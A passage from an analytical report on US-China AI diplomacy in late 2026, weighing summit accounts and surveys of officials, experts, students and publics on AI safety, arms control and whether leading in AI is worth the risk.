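In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the third meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan involved no commitment to slow AI development. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met.

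Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November are hard to reconcile. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, after trade, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's view of what should happen and attributes no remark about AI to Trump.

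BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not specify them, and Xinhua does not mention such an agreement. On the same day, Trump rejected global AI rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi urged cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). "Minimum guardrails" may be a new label for the dialogue and the incident channel, so counting it as a separate agreement would be premature until one of the governments publishes terms.

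The understanding on military AI is better sourced, though only from the US side. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

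Those two versions would restrict the military to very different degrees. If a human had to take part in every military decision, neither country could use drones that choose their own targets or defences that fire faster than a person can react, and the Pentagon would have to rethink much of its planned spending on drones and other autonomous systems. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, it would change little, because no general or president was planning to hand over that decision. The narrower version is more likely, given how little either government has done to prepare for the broader one. Either would be hard to verify, since a weapon that waits for human approval can look just like one that does not.

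Xinhua's readout does not mention a military agreement. Bessent may have been referring to Xi's sentence about human control, in which case the two sides may not agree that they have an understanding. If they do, China's position has shifted slightly since September 2024, when it declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, accepted at a conference in Seoul.

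Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with that competition. The same is true of almost everything else the two governments have agreed on.

It is unclear whether the dialogue round set for November took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation, or talks among their staff, as the round. But neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account of the trip mentions one. If the round was delayed, it was not the first, since the second round after Geneva did not happen on schedule either.

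### Two readings of China's offers

Chinese leaders have called for human control of AI since 2023, and Xi raised it with Trump in both Washington and Shenzhen. They may want restraint, but they may also be trying to slow the United States and win friends in the Global South, as any government in second place would.

The case that China is sincere is stronger than many American officials acknowledge. Chinese technical guidance raises the same concern at home, where there is no foreign audience to impress, and Mythos gave Beijing a concrete reason to fear what the most capable models can do. China may also have kept its offers modest because it thought larger ones were unlikely to succeed. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States unrealistic. She recommends narrow steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint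 exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. The governments have since agreed to two of these.

American hawks think China joins AI talks to delay the separation of the two countries' technology industries and to narrow China's technology gap with the United States, according to Fudan University's summary of their views. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, therefore wants tighter export controls alongside any dialogue. China's proposals give this view some support, because they keep combining safety with demands for access to technology.

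Chinese commentators say much the same about Washington. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, thinks that the United States is using the talks to impose rules that will permanently disadvantage other countries, and that China only wants a fairer voice. Each side suspects the other of using safety to slow it down, but these suspicions are better evidence of what each side fears than of what its rival intends.

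The evidence supports the follower's reading that China wants to catch up and win influence, but not its claim that China wants to hold the United States back. If Beijing mainly wanted to slow the leader, its obvious move would be to propose a freeze on frontier models. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, because Trump would almost certainly refuse, and his refusal would look bad to the 117 countries that had just voted for the UN panel. China has not proposed a freeze. It has asked for fewer barriers to technology, which would speed up its own development rather than slow down America's.

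China's failure to make this proposal also counts against the idea that it puts mutual restraint first, since a government that did would have at least as much reason to make it. Beijing's dislike of foreign inspectors and of a permanent American lead may explain why it hasn't. Either way, China's offers are believable as attempts to prevent misuse and accidental conflict, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop building stronger models.

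### Whether anyone has offered a cap

On the public record, no major government has formally offered its rivals a cap on the capability of AI models or on the computing power used to train them. The only binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, protects human rights and largely exempts national security. Britain, the EU and the United States, then under Biden, signed it. Von der Leyen's call to pace the development of frontier AI did not include a draft agreement. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but no major power proposed a treaty in response.

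A ceiling on AI capability proposed by Washington, or a freeze on the number of advanced chips proposed by Beijing, would be strong evidence that the government making the offer preferred restraint to getting ahead. If both countries agreed to build nothing stronger than today's best American model, Chinese developers, who are not far behind, would soon reach that ceiling, and the United States would have given up its lead. A chip freeze would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would preserve the American advantage in computing power.

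No government has had to accept or refuse such an offer either, which would be the decisive test. The proposals and statements that governments have declined would not have capped anyone's models. The United States has rejected global institutions and a declaration on inclusive AI, and has refused to remove its export controls. China has not joined statements led by American allies.

The lack of offers is weak evidence that each government prefers a unilateral lead to mutual restraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government that ranked mutual restraint first had a 40 per cent chance of proposing a cap by now, and that one that preferred a lead had a 10 per cent chance, perhaps as a bluff. After three years without a proposal, an observer who began with even odds would put the probability that the government prefers a lead at 60 per cent. Secret approaches between the governments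 could change that result. But a cap is easy to propose, and the longer neither government does so, the less likely it is that distrust is the only obstacle. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

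## What officials, experts and publics say when asked

No government has had to accept or refuse a cap on AI, but researchers can still ask people what they would want. Ideally, researchers would ask serving officials to rank the four outcomes and then guess how a rival government would rank them, much as Plous did for nuclear disarmament. Recent surveys on AI cover only parts of that ranking, such as whether speed matters more than safety and how much risk a lead is worth.

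### American national security practitioners

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues comes closest to polling the people who make decisions. They invited 350 people, including some whom earlier participants had suggested, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. The group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House staff.

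The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. That support may have influenced who took part and what they were asked. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may worry about AI more than a typical general or diplomat does. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the options near the top. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where respondents may be tempted to sound responsible.

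When the survey asked 111 respondents to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 per cent chose a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 per cent did the same for speed. The survey's foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution, but the gap is only about three people. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where 12 per cent strongly prioritised safety and only 2 per cent strongly prioritised speed. Few respondents seem to hold the advantage-first view without qualification.

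Respondents worried most about adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, which 72 per cent placed among their top three threats. Automated disinformation came second, at 51 per cent, and 39 per cent chose humans gradually handing over decisions to AI. Governments' own rules also emphasise misuse.

However, the respondents considered loss of control plausible. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. (The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), mistakenly gives the median as the share of respondents who expected this.) Far fewer respondents, 26 per cent, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many evidently think that people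 could lose control of AI without a catastrophe on that scale.

Most of these practitioners thought loss of control was a serious possibility, even though the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. This weakens the explanation that Washington has done little about the risk because officials doubt it will happen. If doubt does explain American policy, the doubters are more likely to be the president and his closest advisers.

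Sixty-one per cent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. Yet respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Only 44 per cent thought it would work well, compared with about three-quarters for testing models. People who want an agreement but don't expect others to keep it would answer this way, as the trust view predicts. But people who put advantage first might also like a treaty that limited Chinese drones. A ban on some autonomous weapons would still leave laboratories free to build stronger models, so people could support it without supporting mutual restraint.

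Respondents also chose the kind of AI that developers should prioritise. Only 10 per cent picked systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, while the other three combinations of purpose and autonomy each drew between 22 and 28 per cent. Leading laboratories are working hard to build general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, but many of these practitioners might not feel that limiting that work would mean giving up much. The question did not cover whether they would feel the same if China were building such systems.

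### How much risk a lead is worth

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. This resembles a question in the worked example, where a government gives up a lead once the risk of catastrophe passes 3.6 per cent.

A person's limit implies something about how bad a catastrophe seems compared with the value of a lead. If leading is worth 100 and restraint 60, as in the worked example, a limit of *t* implies that the loss in a catastrophe is

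*D* = 40 / *t* − 100.

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents | Implied loss in a catastrophe, with a lead worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% | More than 3,900 |
| 1% to under 5% | About 15% | Between 700 and 3,900 |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% | Between 100 and 700 |
| 20% or more | 12% | 100 or less |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% | Unknown |

At least 35 per cent of respondents would therefore give up a lead sooner than the government in the worked example, and 26 per cent would keep it longer. The rest either chose a range that includes 3.6 per cent or gave no figure.

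The 12 per cent who would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more may be indifferent to millions of deaths, or they may set a very high value on leading. If the loss stays at 1,000 and restraint at 60, a limit of 20 per cent implies that a lead is worth 325. In either case, they resemble the "Better dead than Red" officials Hendrycks and colleagues warned about.

The comparison with 3.6 per cent is loose, because that threshold assumes the rival has also agreed to hold back, while the survey question did not say what China would do. Respondents who imagined the United States stopping alone would have been choosing between leading and falling behind, and they would probably accept more risk to avoid falling behind than to avoid a treaty. Their limits might be lower if China also agreed to hold back.

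In the survey, 61 per cent of those who gave a definite answer to both questions put the actual risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. Only 56 people, about half the sample, gave two definite answers. Both questions offered ranges. Among these 56 people, 25 (45 per cent) chose a higher range for the actual risk than for their limit, nine (16 per cent) chose the same range for both, and 22 (39 per cent) chose a lower range for the risk. The 61 per cent combines the first two groups.

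It is unclear whether the nine belong there. Someone who sees a 2 per cent risk and would accept 4 per cent has not reached their limit, although both figures fall in the same range. The survey's text describes the range a respondent chose as the most risk that society should accept, but a chart caption describes it as a risk at which pursuing leadership would be unacceptable. If the text is right, only the 25 clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit. They are fewer than half of those who answered both questions and under a quarter of all respondents, so another chart's heading, which says that most experts put the risk above their own threshold, is an overstatement.

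Those 25 people also might not want the United States to give up its lead. They estimated the risk from AI built anywhere, so someone who expects most of the danger to come from Chinese laboratories could put the risk well above the limit and still want American companies to stay ahead.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked its members and partner institutes abroad about AI in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 80 per cent expected international AI governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. The most common view was that a binding multilateral framework, if one emerged, would result from an agreement between the United States and China. More than 70 per cent thought a binding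 treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent.

These answers are forecasts and don't show what the experts want. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asks how likely a binding treaty with real verification is to be in force by 2035, but not whether the respondent would welcome one.

Forecasts can still influence what governments do. In the worked stag hunt example, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 65 per cent likely to do the same. If officials share the experts' pessimism, they could keep racing even if they would rather stop. But experts might also be pessimistic because they have correctly noticed that governments don't want limits, and the survey doesn't show which is the case.

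It is also weak evidence of what people outside the United States or people in office think. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent lived in North America, 41 per cent were 65 or older, and 12 per cent worked for a national government. Answers to at least one question differed widely by age. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Overall, a small majority expected the capability to spread, but a younger sample could have reversed that result.

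### Students at two leading Chinese universities

Tsinghua and Peking universities educate many of China's future leaders. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, surveyed 1,028 of their students through online forums open only to current students. Of these students, 60.7 per cent disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26 per cent agreed.

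That looks like strong support for cooperation, although a student who thought AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed. On the more demanding question of a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 43 per cent of students were against it and 35 per cent in favour. In American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite, between 51 and 61 per cent supported a pause.

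The second question is better evidence of how these students would rank the outcomes, because a worldwide pause is a mild form of mutual restraint. They may have opposed a pause because they saw little danger. Eighty per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17 per cent were worried that it could threaten the human race. They may also have thought, as their government might, that a pause would preserve the American lead. They answered two years before the break-ins of 2026, when AI was far less capable than it is now.

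Fear of the authorities may also have affected the results. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and Corvino and Li warn that some may have given politically safe answers. The students' strong support for cooperation, and for government regulation (85 per cent), matched official policy. But more students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as the top risk of AI than any other risk. The party is unlikely to welcome that answer, so at least some students seem to have answered frankly.

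### Publics in seven countries

People often say they want both safety and innovation, so Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made them choose. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge of the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. The survey combined these features at random so that the researchers could calculate how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

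| Country | Safety rather than innovation | International rather than national | Government rather than firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22.2 | +3.4 | +5.2 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 | +5.7 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4* | +2.8 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 | −3.0* |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 | −2.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +5.4 | +1.6* |
| China | +1.3* | −4.0 | +10.5 |

\* Too small to distinguish reliably from no effect.

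Respondents in Britain and Germany had the strongest preference for safety, while in China safety made almost no difference to people's choices. Chinese respondents were also the only ones who preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Any agreement on frontier AI would depend on China and the United States, the only two countries whose publics did not favour international rules. The Chinese preference for national rules fits Beijing's emphasis on technological sovereignty better than its calls for a world AI organisation, but it is small. Chinese respondents chose national proposals about 52 per cent of the time and international ones about 48 per cent.

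Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income, and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If officials resemble other well-paid professionals, they may care less about safety than the public does.

That inference has two problems. The first is that this elite consists of high earners, so it includes a well-paid dentist but not a poorly paid diplomat. The second is that the comparison pools all seven countries. High earners made up 48 per cent of the Indian sample and 35 per cent of the Chinese one, but only about 13 per cent of the samples in Britain, Germany and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contains many people from India and China, where people in general care less about safety. It also had a stronger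 preference for government control, as Chinese respondents did, so part of the gap between elites and others may reflect differences between countries.

About 39 per cent of participants failed an attention check, but the results were much the same among those who passed. A more important limitation is that none of the proposals concerned frontier models or involved a rival that might not accept the same rules.

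### How wording changes American answers

Americans' support for leading in AI depends on what alternative pollsters offer, and it is high when they offer none. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 people rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. The combined 77 per cent is close to RAND's figure, and it makes sense to combine them because many people who answer 6 or 7 probably mean "somewhat important".

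Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's preference for caution.

Gallup's options did not mention China, but mentioning it does not necessarily change the result. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters wanted careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The polling firm Change Research made the trade-off more explicit in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most preferred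 stricter rules even if that might give China the lead.

A question with different options gives the opposite impression. In an earlier survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked which was the greater risk to American safety, a China that leads the world in AI or rapid AI development in the United States. More people chose China. But people can fear a Chinese lead more and still want strict rules at home. In that survey too, only a minority favored rapid development.

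Taken literally, the answers in Swartz's report mean that voters would rather fall behind than race. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt would fit that preference, because falling behind is the worst outcome in both. More likely, many of these voters doubted that a few safety rules would make the country lose its lead, or thought the lead was already gone. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36 per cent of Americans said China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 per cent said the United States was. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

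None of these polls included a limit that would also bind China. Corvino and Li cite a November 2023 poll that did, though only for weapons. In that poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, found that 59 per cent of voters supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20 per cent did not. A month earlier, 71 per cent of adults in another of its polls had disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Americans who want to keep technology from China may therefore also want a deal with it. These results fit the trust view, but the public may also see drones and chips as separate issues.

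### Officials in Europe and China

None of these surveys sampled European or Chinese officials, and the CFR survey reached only about a dozen people who said they lived in Europe and fewer in East Asia. Other surveys may have sampled such officials, but that research is probably rare, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data even on the American national security community. Chinese officials would also have good reason not to tell a foreign researcher that they disagreed with their government.

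Public statements by officials and their advisers are a partial substitute. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected statements from both countries and found experts in each who feared AI systems escaping human control. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off not discovering uranium. He and Andrew Yao also signed a joint statement with Western scientists supporting red lines for AI and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

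Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such fears are. Its Chinese material also comes mostly from scientists and published policy. A survey of a hundred Chinese officials who could answer anonymously and safely would be far more informative, but it is hard to see who could carry one out.

### From individuals to governments

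Public opinion has not predicted AI policy well. British respondents had the strongest preference for safety in the seven-country experiment, yet Britain has no law on frontier models. In the United States, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) found in May that nearly eight in ten voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. A few days later, Trump's June order left testing voluntary. Voters may want rules, but not enough to change their vote, and a government can ignore such a preference for a long time.

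The practitioners know more than the public and are closer to power, but many have left government and can speak freely because they no longer have to defend a department's policy or budget. Of the respondents with government experience, 47 per cent had served in the Department of Defense. Its current head, Pete Hegseth, puts speed first. A respondent who leans towards safety in a survey might carry out that policy in office, or might never be appointed.

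Majority support among individuals also doesn't determine what governments decide. If senators held the same views as the practitioners, the 61 per cent who favour arms control for AI weapons would still fall short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty. A president who opposed such a treaty could also decline to negotiate one, whatever senators thought.

The surveys are more useful for predicting what would happen if an American leader wanted restraint. Such a leader would find support among voters and would probably not face united opposition from national security staff. People in Washington who talk about an AI race often imply otherwise, and politicians who believe them may overestimate how much a limit on AI would hurt them politically.

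They also give some support to the view that the United States has no settled ranking. Among people with similar careers and access to similar information, more than a third would accept a risk of catastrophe for the sake of AI leadership only if it were below 1 per cent, while about one in eight would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. If one president took advice from the cautious group and the next from the more risk-tolerant one, American policy could reverse without any change in China's actions or in anyone's estimate of the danger.
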